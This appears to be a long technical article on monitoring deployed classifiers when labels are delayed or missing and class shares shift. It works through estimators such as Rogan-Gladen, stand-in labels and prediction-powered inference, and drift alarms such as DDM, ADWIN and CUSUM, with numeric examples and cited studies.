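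A team can correct for this by comparing windows of equal label age. It stores the date of each prediction and the date its label arrived, then evaluates every window using only the labels that arrived within, say, 14 days of the prediction. If 30 of the reference window's 100 positives had also been confirmed after 14 days, both windows show a prior of 3 percent. That figure is too low for both, but the comparison is fair. Dividing the number of confirmed positives by the share usually confirmed in time estimates the final count, here 30 / 0.30 = 100.

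This works only if labels arrive as quickly as before. If investigators fall behind and confirm 20 percent of positives within 14 days, down from 30 percent, the estimate of p drops by a third even if p itself has not changed. To detect such a slowdown, the team can look at slightly older windows and check what share of the positives confirmed within 60 days were confirmed in the first 14, and whether that share has changed.

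The date assigned to each case also matters. Shankar and colleagues kept labels for only 10 percent of their taxi predictions and delayed each label by a random number of days. When they counted each ride on the day its label arrived, the measured accuracy curve departed from the true one. Each window in that curve mixes recent rides with older ones. Grouping rides by the date of the ride avoids this mixing, but the latest windows then have few labels.

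### Counting only the labelled cases

Leaving out the unlabelled cases kept recall and specificity correct in the table, but p and precision were still wrong. The estimate of p can be too high or too low. For example, a lender may see a one-year loan default in the third month but can't call a loan good until the year is over. Defaults therefore get their labels first, and p looks too high in recent windows.

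When label delay depends only on class, it distorts p, precision and accuracy, and makes recall noisier and less current. In one run of a simulation by Prati and de Faria, positives got their labels 60 steps after the prediction and negatives after 5, where a step is the arrival of one case. Measured recall was 0.86, while true recall was 0.71. In 200 runs of a similar simulation with such delays, the average error in measured recall was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.066. The gap in the single run was therefore probably mostly chance, since the labelled positives are older and fewer than the positives in the full window. Prati and de Faria attribute it to the over-representation of the class that gets its labels first, but recall counts only positives, so extra negatives cannot change it.

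### Stand-in labels

Prati and de Faria use the model's probabilities to count unlabelled cases instead of leaving them out. A flagged case with a calibrated probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the true positives and 0.7 to the false positives. When the real label arrives, the program subtracts these fractions and adds 1 to the correct count. It has to store the fractions because the calibration may have changed by then. The calibration is based on the cases that already have labels.

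The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the stand-ins are calibrated. Prati and de Faria tried eight versions of the stand-ins in a simulation, some deliberately miscalibrated, and the error in recall grew linearly with the calibration error. Using a classifier's uncorrected scores can make the estimate badly wrong. On a stream of card payments in which only 0.17 percent were fraudulent, stand-ins made from uncorrected scores gave an F1 of 0.95 when the true F1 was 0.01. The classifier had given high scores to the cases it flagged, so nearly every flagged case without a label counted as a true positive.

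Class-dependent delay also distorts the calibration, which is fitted to a sample where the quickly labelled class is too common. In the simulation where plain recall had an average error of −0.003, the average error with the stand-ins was +0.055.

A change in p is the most serious problem here. A calibrated probability estimates P(y | x), which changes under label shift. In the complaint example, 87.5 percent of flagged messages and 25 percent of the rest were complaints in the reference window. The company then fixes its product, and the classifier flags 54 percent of messages instead of 72. Stand-ins with the old probabilities give these estimates for the current window.

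| | True value | With the old stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The stand-ins show only about a third of the fall in p, and the rest appears as a false drop in recall and a false rise in specificity. Recalibrating on new labels helps, but those labels arrive late, which is why the team needed stand-ins. Stand-ins therefore suit short delays and a fairly stable class mix. If the delay is longer than the window, the window never contains a real label, and the reported recall depends entirely on the model's own probabilities.

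### Labels that depend on the model's decision

A lender that rejects every applicant the classifier flags never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. If nobody else supplies the labels, the labelled cases include no flagged applicants, so measured recall is zero for any classifier, however long the lender waits.

A small random audit lets a lender estimate the share of defaulters when it sees outcomes only for the loans it grants. If the first example is scaled up to 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them would default. The classifier flags 1,250 applicants, of whom 800 would default, and the lender approves the other 8,750, of whom 200 default. The lender also grants loans to a random tenth of the flagged applicants. Of these 125, 80 default and 45 repay.

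The same problem appears in reverse when staff review cases by hand. They usually concentrate on flagged cases, which contain most of the positives. Suppose they check all 1,250 flagged cases but only one in ten of the unflagged ones. They then see 2,125 cases, of which 820 are positive.

| | All 10,000 cases | Lender: all unflagged, a tenth of flagged | Reviewers: all flagged, a tenth of unflagged |
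|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 10% | 3.2% | 39% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Precision is right in both samples because it depends only on flagged cases, and the labeled ones are either all of the flagged cases or a random selection of them. Every other measure is wrong and also changes with the reviewers' workload. If the reviewers double the share of unflagged cases they check, to one in five, the apparent prior falls from 39 to 28 percent, even though the incoming cases have not changed.

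Weighting back counts each labelled case as one divided by its probability of getting a label. In the lender's sample, each audited applicant counts ten times and each approved applicant counts once. This gives 800 + 200 = 1,000 defaults, a prior of 10 percent and a recall of 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. In the reviewers' sample, each unflagged case counts ten times, and the result is the same.

Weighting also amplifies sampling noise. The reviewers find 20 missed positives, but they could easily have found 15 or 25 by chance. Each counts as ten, so the estimated recall could range from about 0.76 to 0.84.

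Prati and de Faria compared the two corrections on streams where they hid the labels of all but a random 10 percent of flagged cases. The figures are the average error in recall.

| Method | Simulated stream | Card fraud, no delay | Card fraud, delayed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Weighting by audit probability | −0.03 | −0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| Calibrated stand-ins | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

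Weighting was the more reliable method on the fraud data when the counts covered the whole stream. With a memory of about a thousand payments, it had fewer than two frauds to work with on average and was off by −0.29. In the simulated stream, which gave recent cases more weight, its results varied over five times as much between runs as those of the stand-ins. The researchers also knew the exact audit probability because they had set it. When they made flagged positives six times as likely to get a label as flagged negatives but still weighted the labels as if the audit were random, the error was +0.23. An audit in which staff pick the cases that look interesting therefore cannot replace a random one.

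Audits cost money and can cause other harm. The lender in the example makes 125 loans it knows are risky, and 80 of them go bad. In fraud detection, an audit means letting suspicious payments through, and in medicine it could mean withholding treatment, which is usually unacceptable.

The audit also has to be large enough to contain positives. Prati and de Faria derive the window length needed for a given chance of at least one labelled positive. If 1 percent of cases are positive and a random 10 percent get labels, a 95 percent chance requires a window of about 3,000 cases, plus the length of the delay. Measuring recall takes dozens of positives, so it needs a far longer window or a larger audit. A window is more likely to contain no positives if they come in bursts. For two classes that each made up about 8 percent of a simulated stream, the formula for independent arrivals gives less than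 a 1 percent chance of none in a window of 60 cases. Because the arrivals came in bursts, 58 percent of windows had none.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a model's prediction can change the label. If a hospital treats the patients whom a model flags as high risk, some of them will avoid the predicted event. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, discuss a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system made high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics and reduced deaths in hospital.

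If the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are patients, the model flags 80 of the 100 who would have the event without extra treatment, along with 45 others. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 40 of their 80 events. The records now show 60 events instead of 100, so the prior has fallen from 10 to 6 percent, recall from 0.80 to 40 / 60 = 0.67, and precision from 0.64 to 40 / 125 = 0.32. The model is as good as before, but its measured recall and precision fall further the more effective the treatment is. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the flagged patients' risk without treatment.

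Looking only at untreated patients avoids the effect of treatment on outcomes, but leaves mostly people with low predicted risk. Which patients go untreated also depends on how far clinicians trust the model, which can change with experience. Weighting by the probability of treatment, as in the credit audit, requires probabilities that nobody knows here. A better model also makes measurement harder, because clinicians then treat nearly all high-risk patients and hardly any low-risk ones. In simulations in which clinicians followed the predictions closely, a monitor that used such weights never detected a real decline, even with the true probabilities.

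Feng, Gossmann and colleagues instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time and check whether the share who have the event changes. This is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It is also valid if the two are related but the resulting bias stays constant over time. When clinicians also base treatment on other recorded facts, the comparison can hold those constant too.

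The method removes the effect of treatment, but the event rate at a given predicted risk still depends on the class prior, by Bayes' rule. If the disease simply becomes rarer, fewer patients at each level of predicted risk will have the event, and the monitor will react. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. The alarm alone doesn't identify the cause, and they list several possibilities, including a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic and the effects of the virus on patients' health.

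### Estimating the class prior from the flagged share

The classifier's own output is available on the first day. If recall and the false positive rate have stayed the same, the share of cases it flags is enough to calculate p. The flagged cases consist of true positives and false positives, so

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

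In the first example, the classifier flagged 125 of 1,000 cases, so p = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. This is the correct prior, whereas the confirmed labels at that time gave 3 percent.

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that the people involved were vulnerable. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of them. The researchers used a human review of the model's decisions to correct for its errors, with a simulation based on a similar idea to the formula, and the estimate fell to 5.0 percent, with an interval from 3.7 to 6.5.

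The formula is unreliable when few cases are positive, because most of the flagged cases are then false positives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments, as judged by a language model. On 164 pairs with known answers, the judge had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which means a false positive rate of 3.2 percent. If it calls fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs similar, the formula gives a negative number, which the study sets to zero. The false positive rate was measured from three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. If the judge flagged 5 percent of pairs, the real share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 5 percent. The study rightly includes this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling both rates along with the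 papers.

Low recall also limits what the formula can estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents. In one batch, the checker flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover defects from a flagged share of zero. For batches with some flags, the paper calculates that one flag in ten cases would imply that 29 to 56 percent of the cases had defects, and treats this as a rough order of magnitude.

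### Several classes and full scores

With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class. The share of cases that the model assigns to class A is the sum, over all true classes, of each class's share times the rate at which the model labels that class as A. The rates come from the confusion matrix on old labelled data, the predicted shares come from the current window, and the true shares are the unknowns. Solving the equations means inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it uses only the model's predictions, and the model can be biased or badly calibrated. They trace earlier versions of the method to epidemiology in 1966.

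The method rests on three conditions:

- The cases within each class look the same as before.
- Every class in the current window also appears in the old labelled data.
- The model's predictions differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution.

If the model cannot tell two classes apart, many different class shares fit the equations equally well, and if it can barely do so, the estimate is very noisy. *Adapting to Online Label Shift* applies the method to successive time windows and raises the same concern, since inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in the old rates. With only two classes, the same problem arises when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the divisor is then small.

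Each window also needs enough cases to estimate the predicted shares precisely, which limits how short the windows can be in a scheme like the one in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022).

A second method uses the scores instead of the final decisions. Saerens and colleagues proposed it in 2002 as an application of expectation-maximisation, a general algorithm for problems with missing data. It repeats two steps:

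1. Adjust each case's probability to the current estimate of p. The odds that the case is positive are multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over the window. The result is the new estimate of p.

In the complaint example, the old probabilities are 0.875 for the 54 percent of messages with a flag and 0.25 for the rest, and p starts at 0.70. The first average is 0.59, which matches the estimate from the stand-in labels because that method in effect stops after one round. With p at 0.59, the probabilities drop to 0.81 and 0.17, and the average falls to 0.52. The next round gives 0.47, and the estimates settle at 0.40, the true share.

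This method needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* ranks it and the confusion-matrix approach as the two leading methods of their kind, and notes that later work rarely mentions the calibration requirement. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a neural network with a single parameter, leaves the average predicted probabilities systematically different from the true class shares, even on data like those used for the calibration. This bias needs correcting first, or the algorithm will report a shift where there is none.

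### Why these estimates cannot show that the model has got worse

All three methods assume that the rates within each class have stayed the same, so they can't test that assumption, and the evidence from medical tests gives reason to doubt it. When the share of flagged messages falls from 72 to 54 percent, the formula gives a p of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.78. But the flagged share would also fall to 54 percent if p had stayed at 0.70 and recall had fallen from 0.90 to 0.64, and accuracy would then be 0.66. An accuracy figure calculated from the estimated p therefore shows only what accuracy would be if the rates within each class hadn't changed.

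If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, the share of cases the classifier flags must lie between them. A share clearly outside that range means that at least one of the rates has changed, but the rates can also change while the share stays inside it.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou explain that the problem is general because the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way while the inputs look the same, and unlabelled data would not reveal the change. In their experiments, relying on sparse joint shift, the looser assumption described earlier, cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66 percent, but this assumption can also fail.

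*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* measured how far a wrong assumption about what has changed can throw off an estimate of F1. The model in question predicts which users will leave a music service. In one scenario, users actually listened less, and in the other, a faulty database join recorded zero activity for half of them. Reweighting old cases to match the current inputs gave an estimate that was off by 0.01 in the first scenario and 0.16 in the second. A method that assumes only the recording has changed was off by 0.41 and 0.05. Assuming that F1 had not changed was off by 0.12 and 0.09, so in both scenarios the method with the wrong assumption was less accurate than making no adjustment.

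### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

A small random sample of current labels removes the need to assume that the classifier's error rates have stayed fixed. Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's output on all cases and uses the sample to measure how far that output is off. Suppose the classifier flags 12.5 percent of 10,000 cases, and staff label a random 200 cases from the same window. The classifier had flagged 25 of the 200, and 20 of the 200 are positive. The flagged share in the sample is 2.5 points too high, so the estimate of p is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10 percent. Both figures come from the current window, so the estimate does not depend on recall staying the same.

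*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimate with the Rogan-Gladen formula and proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance when both use the same labelled sample. For the example, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the paper's formulas give the following standard errors.

| Estimate of p | Standard error, in percentage points |
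|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, rates from the 200 labels | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old rates taken as exact | 0.4 |

The tuned version gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative. Rogan-Gladen does worse than the labels alone here mainly because it estimates the false positive rate from only 180 negatives, and that rate applies to nine cases in ten. With old rates from a large test set, it looks far more precise than the other methods, but that precision depends on the rates still being right. A sensible routine is to use the old rates for a quick daily estimate and check it against a random sample of labels every week or month.

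*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to continuous monitoring. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. It estimates the deployed model's average loss, such as its error rate, using a second model's provisional labels for the unlabelled cases. It then corrects the estimate using the difference between the provisional and true labels on the labelled cases. It raises an alarm when the average loss since deployment is reliably higher than the loss before deployment plus a tolerance. The guarantee on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is.

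They tested it on an image classifier that received increasingly noisy pictures and a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 on.

| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss passes the tolerated level | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with prediction-powered monitoring | about 760 | about 500 |
| Alarm with the labelled cases only | about 800 | about 530 |

A monitor without labels raised no alarm on the images during the test period. The gain over using the labelled cases alone is modest, about 30 to 40 steps, and each step saved requires one fewer label. A better second model increases the gain. On the questions, the average time to alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest model tested to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

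The monitor tracks average loss, so a change in p alone can trigger an alarm. The complaint classifier's error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.22 when complaints became rarer, so with a tolerance below 0.06 this monitor would eventually raise an alarm even though the model had not changed. A team could apply the same correction to the four cells of the confusion matrix and calculate p, recall and specificity from them. But at one label per step and a prior of 10 percent, it would have only about 76 labelled positives by step 760, enough to estimate a recall of 0.80 to within about nine percentage points.

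## Setting alarms that ignore a change in class shares alone

The best-known alarms for deployed classifiers track the error rate (one minus accuracy), which changes with the class prior p. An alarm on recall and specificity avoids this problem, but it needs many positives and a carefully chosen threshold.

### Alarms on the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced a method now known as DDM, short for drift detection method. It needs a label soon after each prediction and works as follows:

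1. After each case, update the error rate e so far and its standard error s = √(e × (1 − e) / n), where n is the number of cases.
2. Remember e and s from the moment when e + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when e + s exceeds the lowest e by two of the remembered standard errors.
4. Declare drift when it exceeds the lowest e by three. Then train a new model on the cases since the warning and start again.

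Suppose the complaint classifier has handled 1,000 messages from the reference window. Its error rate is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.012, so the warning level is 0.183 and the drift level is 0.195. The company then fixes its product, complaints fall from 70 to 40 percent of messages, and the error rate on new messages is 0.22. If errors arrive at exactly these rates, DDM gives a warning after about 270 new messages and declares drift after about 740. It then replaces the model, which has not changed, with one trained on the roughly 470 messages that arrived between the warning and the drift declaration.

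DDM reacts only when the error rate rises. In the earlier example where recall fell from 0.60 to 0.40 while positives became rarer, the error rate fell from 0.12 to 0.08, so DDM would raise no alarm.

The original tests could not have revealed either problem. Gama and colleagues used eight artificial data sets in which each class made up half the examples throughout. They also ran the method on census data from a single point in time, where it never detected drift, and took this as evidence that it resists false alarms.

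ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removes the need to choose a window length in advance. It keeps a window of recent results, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compare the average error of the two parts.
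3. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly produce in parts of that size, report a change and drop the older part.
4. Otherwise, let the window grow.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN reports a change that did not happen or misses one that did. These limits apply to the average of whatever numbers the user feeds in, so if the error rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22, ADWIN is right to report a change, whatever caused it. Unlike DDM, ADWIN also reacts to a fall in the error rate, so in the other example it would report a change that looks like an improvement.

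Both methods ignore a change in p only if recall equals specificity. Otherwise, with enough cases, a change in p will trigger an alarm even if recall and specificity differ only slightly.

### A separate running estimate for each class

Prati and de Faria propose keeping two running estimates instead. When a case turns out to be positive, the program updates recall and leaves specificity alone. When it turns out to be negative, the program does the opposite. The update for recall is

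new recall = α × old recall + (1 − α) × (1 if the classifier flagged the case, otherwise 0)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older positives lose weight in the estimate. At α = 0.98, each new positive has a weight of 2 percent, so the estimate is roughly an average over the last 50 positives. If estimated recall is 0.90 and the classifier misses the next complaint, the estimate falls to 0.882. It stays there until another complaint arrives, no matter how many other messages come first.

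A single test compares both estimates with the reference window:

statistic = (change in recall)² / (variance of both recall estimates) + (change in specificity)² / (variance of both specificity estimates)

An alarm goes off when the statistic exceeds a threshold. The statistic squares the changes in recall and specificity, so a fall in recall cannot cancel out a rise in specificity, as it can in balanced accuracy.

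Suppose the reference window holds 1,000 messages, 700 of them complaints, and α is 0.98. The running estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 99 cases. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and specificity stays at 0.70, the statistic is about 5.7. With a threshold of 12, a drop in recall alone would trigger an alarm only when estimated recall fell to about 0.74.

Letting all four counts of the confusion matrix fade with each new case would be simpler, but the recall calculated from them would again depend on p. Periods with many positives count for more, as with the long windows described earlier, so if recall and p fall together, the estimate stays too high for a while.

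Averaging by time also leaves few positives in memory when p is low. A memory of 50 cases holds about 25 positives at p = 0.50 but only two or three at p = 0.05, so a single miss can change recall drastically. Averaging by class always keeps about 50 positives in memory, but at p = 0.05 they stretch back over about 1,000 cases, so the estimate reacts slowly.

### Tests on simulated streams

Prati and de Faria compared several alarms on simulated streams of 1,000 to 3,000 cases, setting the classifiers' recall and specificity themselves. Halfway through, they cut p to a half or a fifth of its starting value, or lowered one of the two rates by 0.2. For each alarm, they counted how many runs had at least one false alarm when nothing changed, and how many more runs had one when only p changed.

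| Alarm | False alarms, no change | Extra false alarms, only p changes | Specificity drop detected | Recall drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM on the error rate | 7% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| DDM on each class separately | 21% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |
| Combined test, averaged by class | 5% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |
| Combined test, averaged by time | 5% | +6.4 points | 74% | 53% |
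| Test on the model part of a metric's change | 5% | +5.5 points | 44% | 53% |

DDM's extra false alarms averaged +4.5 points but varied widely between settings. There were none when recall and specificity were equal. With a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the complaint classifier's rates, they reached +70 points in the worst setting. For the combined test averaged by class, the most extra false alarms in any single setting was +4.5 points, about what chance produces in 200 runs.

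With default thresholds, DDM applied to each class separately raised a false alarm in one of every five runs without any change. It looks like the best detector in the table, but a fair comparison would need a stricter threshold, which would also reduce its detection rates. ADWIN applied to each class separately raised hardly any alarms.

The last row uses the slope-based split described earlier, which Prati and de Faria first proposed as a detector. They now recommend it only for explaining a change or sorting alarms after they fire. The split gives little weight to specificity when positives are rare.

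The combined test missed nearly half of the recall drops, mainly because there were too few positives. In streams of 1,000 cases, it detected 19 percent of recall drops when there were about 25 positives after the change and 85 percent when there were about 250. It detected 85 to 87 percent of specificity drops at every p, because negatives were never scarce. The typical delay in detecting a sudden drop in specificity was 119 cases in the shorter streams.

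With three or more classes, the alarm should use the rows of the confusion matrix, because the specificity of one class against the rest depends on the mix of the others. Prati and de Faria tested this on computer network traffic with a normal class and four types of attack. A fivefold increase in the two rarest types lowered the specificity of the normal class from 0.955 to 0.880 with the same classifier. Alarms on each class against the rest had 12 or 61 points of extra false alarms, depending on α, while alarms on the rows had none. But the rarest type produced only about five cases in 3,000, too few for any alarm to detect a change in its recall.

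### Real data in the original order

The simulated errors were independent of one another, but real errors seldom are. Prati and de Faria therefore repeated the test with real classifiers on four public data sets, drawing cases at random from each class as in their test of the stepwise split. The test averaged by class again raised no extra false alarms. It also detected a deliberately damaged model in 90 to 99 percent of runs.

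The researchers then kept the cases within each class in their original order. On the electricity market and airline data, thresholds set on shuffled cases gave false alarms in 68 to 99 percent of runs in which they had changed nothing. When they set the thresholds on data in the original order, the false alarms disappeared, but the test detected almost none of the damaged models.

One cause is that errors cluster in time. Neighbouring half-hours in an electricity market are alike, so fifty consecutive cases contain much less information than fifty chosen at random. On the electricity data, the running estimate of recall varied about 21 times as much as the formula for independent cases implies. Prati and de Faria corrected for this and got the following results.

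| | Electricity, before | Electricity, after | Airlines, before | Airlines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 99% | 22–25% | 73–78% | 45–51% |
| Damaged model detected | 91–97% | 9–29% | 91–95% | 60–81% |

The researchers also estimated the correction from the whole stream, which a team would not have in advance. When they used only the first 600 cases, false alarms remained at 56 to 74 percent.

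They attribute the remaining alarms to real changes in the cases within each class, which their experiment could not separate from the effect they were testing. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore have been correct. The test ignores a change in p, but in a real stream it may react to so many other changes that an alarm is weak evidence that the model needs repair.

The experiments thus support the method's main claim only where the cases within each class stay the same. A team should not copy a published threshold, but it can replay its own past data in the original order and count how often the alarm would have fired in periods when the model was known to work well. If the alarm would have fired constantly, the reference window is probably too short to cover ordinary variation.

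There is little other evidence. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

### Choosing windows by the number of positives

The standard error of recall is √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of positives). With a recall of 0.90 and 100 positives, it is 0.03, so a measured recall anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96 is consistent with no change. The number of negatives doesn't affect this error, so a week with 100,000 cases can still be too short to detect a change in recall if few of them are positive.

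The next table gives the number of positives that each of two windows needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in recall from 0.90. These counts hold for independent cases and a single comparison at the 5 percent significance level.

| Drop in recall | Positives per window | Cases per window at p = 0.40 | Cases per window at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 60 | 150 | 6,000 |
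| 0.90 to 0.80 | 200 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 680 | 1,700 | 68,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.88 | 3,800 | 9,500 | 380,000 |

Windows for recall should close after a set number of positives, such as 200, rather than a set number of days, so that the sampling error of the estimate stays about the same when p changes. With weekly windows, a fall in p from 0.40 to 0.05 would leave an eighth as many positives, and recall would fluctuate more even if the model were unchanged. Someone watching the chart could easily mistake those fluctuations for instability in the model.

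The disadvantage is that a window of 200 positives takes eight times as long to fill if positives become eight times rarer, so the dashboard should show the dates the window covers. Switching detectors won't make up for the missing positives, but a team that can't wait can look only for larger drops, combine several kinds of positives, or pay for more labels.

Short windows may contain no positives. In a set of card payments of which 0.17 percent were fraudulent, Prati and de Faria found no fraud in 38 percent of windows of 1,000 payments. If frauds occurred independently, the figure would have been 18 percent, but they come in clusters. Recall in such a window is zero divided by zero, which some software reports as 0, and this can set off an alarm. The dashboard should leave recall blank for these windows.

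### Repeated checks and false alarms

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it runs. With 52 independent weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93 percent. Overlapping windows share data, so the chance is smaller than this formula gives but still far above 5 percent.

With Prati and de Faria's combined test, a single check at a threshold of 11.8 has only about a 0.3 percent chance of a false alarm. But the program checks after every case, hundreds or thousands of times in a run. Depending on α, between 8 and 68 percent of runs without any change had at least one false alarm.

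They solved this by simulation. A team can do the same in four steps:

1. Simulate many streams in which nothing changes, with the same length, p, recall, specificity and α as the real one.
2. Record the highest value that the statistic reaches in each stream.
3. Choose the threshold that only 5 percent of these highest values exceed.
4. Check the threshold on a second set of simulated streams.

With α = 0.98, p = 0.50 and both rates at 0.85, the threshold was 12.0 for streams of 1,000 cases and 20.8 for streams of 3,000. Each threshold therefore applies only to a run of the planned length, and an alarm that runs three times as long will have a higher chance of a false alarm than intended. The tests in original order showed that the simulation should also reproduce any clustering of errors.

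Running many alarms at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking one alarm many times does. A team that tests recall and specificity in ten regions has 20 alarms. If each has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64 percent. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend methods that limit the share of alarms that are false and remain valid under continuous checking.

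### Alarms on any harmful rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the cause of a change should not determine whether an alarm fires. They want an alarm whenever the model does noticeably more harm than before, and none when the data change without much effect on performance. Their procedure is as follows:

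1. Choose a loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and a tolerance, such as three percentage points.
2. On labelled data from before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit for the average loss.
3. After each new label, recalculate a lower confidence limit for the average loss since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

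Step 3 uses a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability, because an ordinary confidence interval would fail under repeated checks. If the loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent (or another level the team chooses), however long the monitor runs. The cases must be independent, but their distribution may drift.

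Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of label shift that should not trigger an alarm. The share of one class falls from 70 to 30 percent, but the two classes hardly overlap, so a good model remains accurate on both. For the complaint classifier, however, the procedure will eventually raise an alarm when complaints become rarer if the tolerance is below 0.06, as will the prediction-powered monitor described earlier.

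Such an alarm would not be false in their sense, because the staff do have more errors to deal with, but it is not evidence that the model has got worse.

The procedure can be slow to raise an alarm because it averages the loss over the whole period since deployment. If the complaint classifier had handled 50,000 messages with an error rate of 0.16, it would take another 50,000 at 0.22 for the average to reach 0.19, the level that a tolerance of 0.03 allows. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because a level of 5 percent then ensures only that false alarms are at least 20 cases apart on average. An average gap of 10,000 cases would require a level of about 0.01 percent.

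The same procedure can also ignore a change in p. If a team feeds it only the positives, with a missed positive as the loss, it tests whether recall has fallen by more than the tolerance. A second copy can test specificity in the same way on the negatives, and the two copies can share the permitted 5 percent. The team then does not need to simulate a threshold for each length of run, but it still needs enough positives.

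Dolin and colleagues, who write about medical AI, test separately for a change in the data and then for a loss of performance beyond a set tolerance. Their test for concept drift compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels and assumes that the distribution of inputs has not changed. A change in class shares alone also alters the joint distribution, so it can trigger this test.

### Alarms on the class prior itself

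Sometimes the change in p is what people need to know about. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) gives the example of dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. Doctors can use a classifier to diagnose it from simple measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. During an outbreak, a larger share of patients have dengue, but the disease's symptoms stay the same. An alarm would warn the health authorities and show that the classifier's probabilities are out of date.

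Their method needs no new labels. For each case, it calculates how much more likely the input would be under a new prior than under the old one. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the two priors and the calibrated probability that the case is positive:

ratio = (new p / old p) × probability + ((1 − new p) / (1 − old p)) × (1 − probability)

Suppose the share of complaints, p, falls from 0.70 to 0.40. At the old share, a flagged message has a 0.875 probability of being a complaint, and an unflagged message has a 0.25 probability. The likelihood ratio of the new share to the old is 0.75 for a flagged message and 1.64 for an unflagged one. A running score, known as CUSUM, multiplies these ratios together and resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. While 72 percent of messages are flagged, the score tends to shrink. Once only 54 percent are flagged, it grows by about 7.5 percent per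 message. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the score takes roughly 95 messages to trigger an alarm, and false alarms are at least 1,000 messages apart on average.

Nobody knows the new prior in advance, so Evans and G'Sell average over a range of possible values. They use only a limited number of recent cases, which keeps the calculation manageable. They report that the method outperformed other detectors in simulations and worked well on real dengue data. It still did well in simulations when the label shift assumption was slightly wrong.

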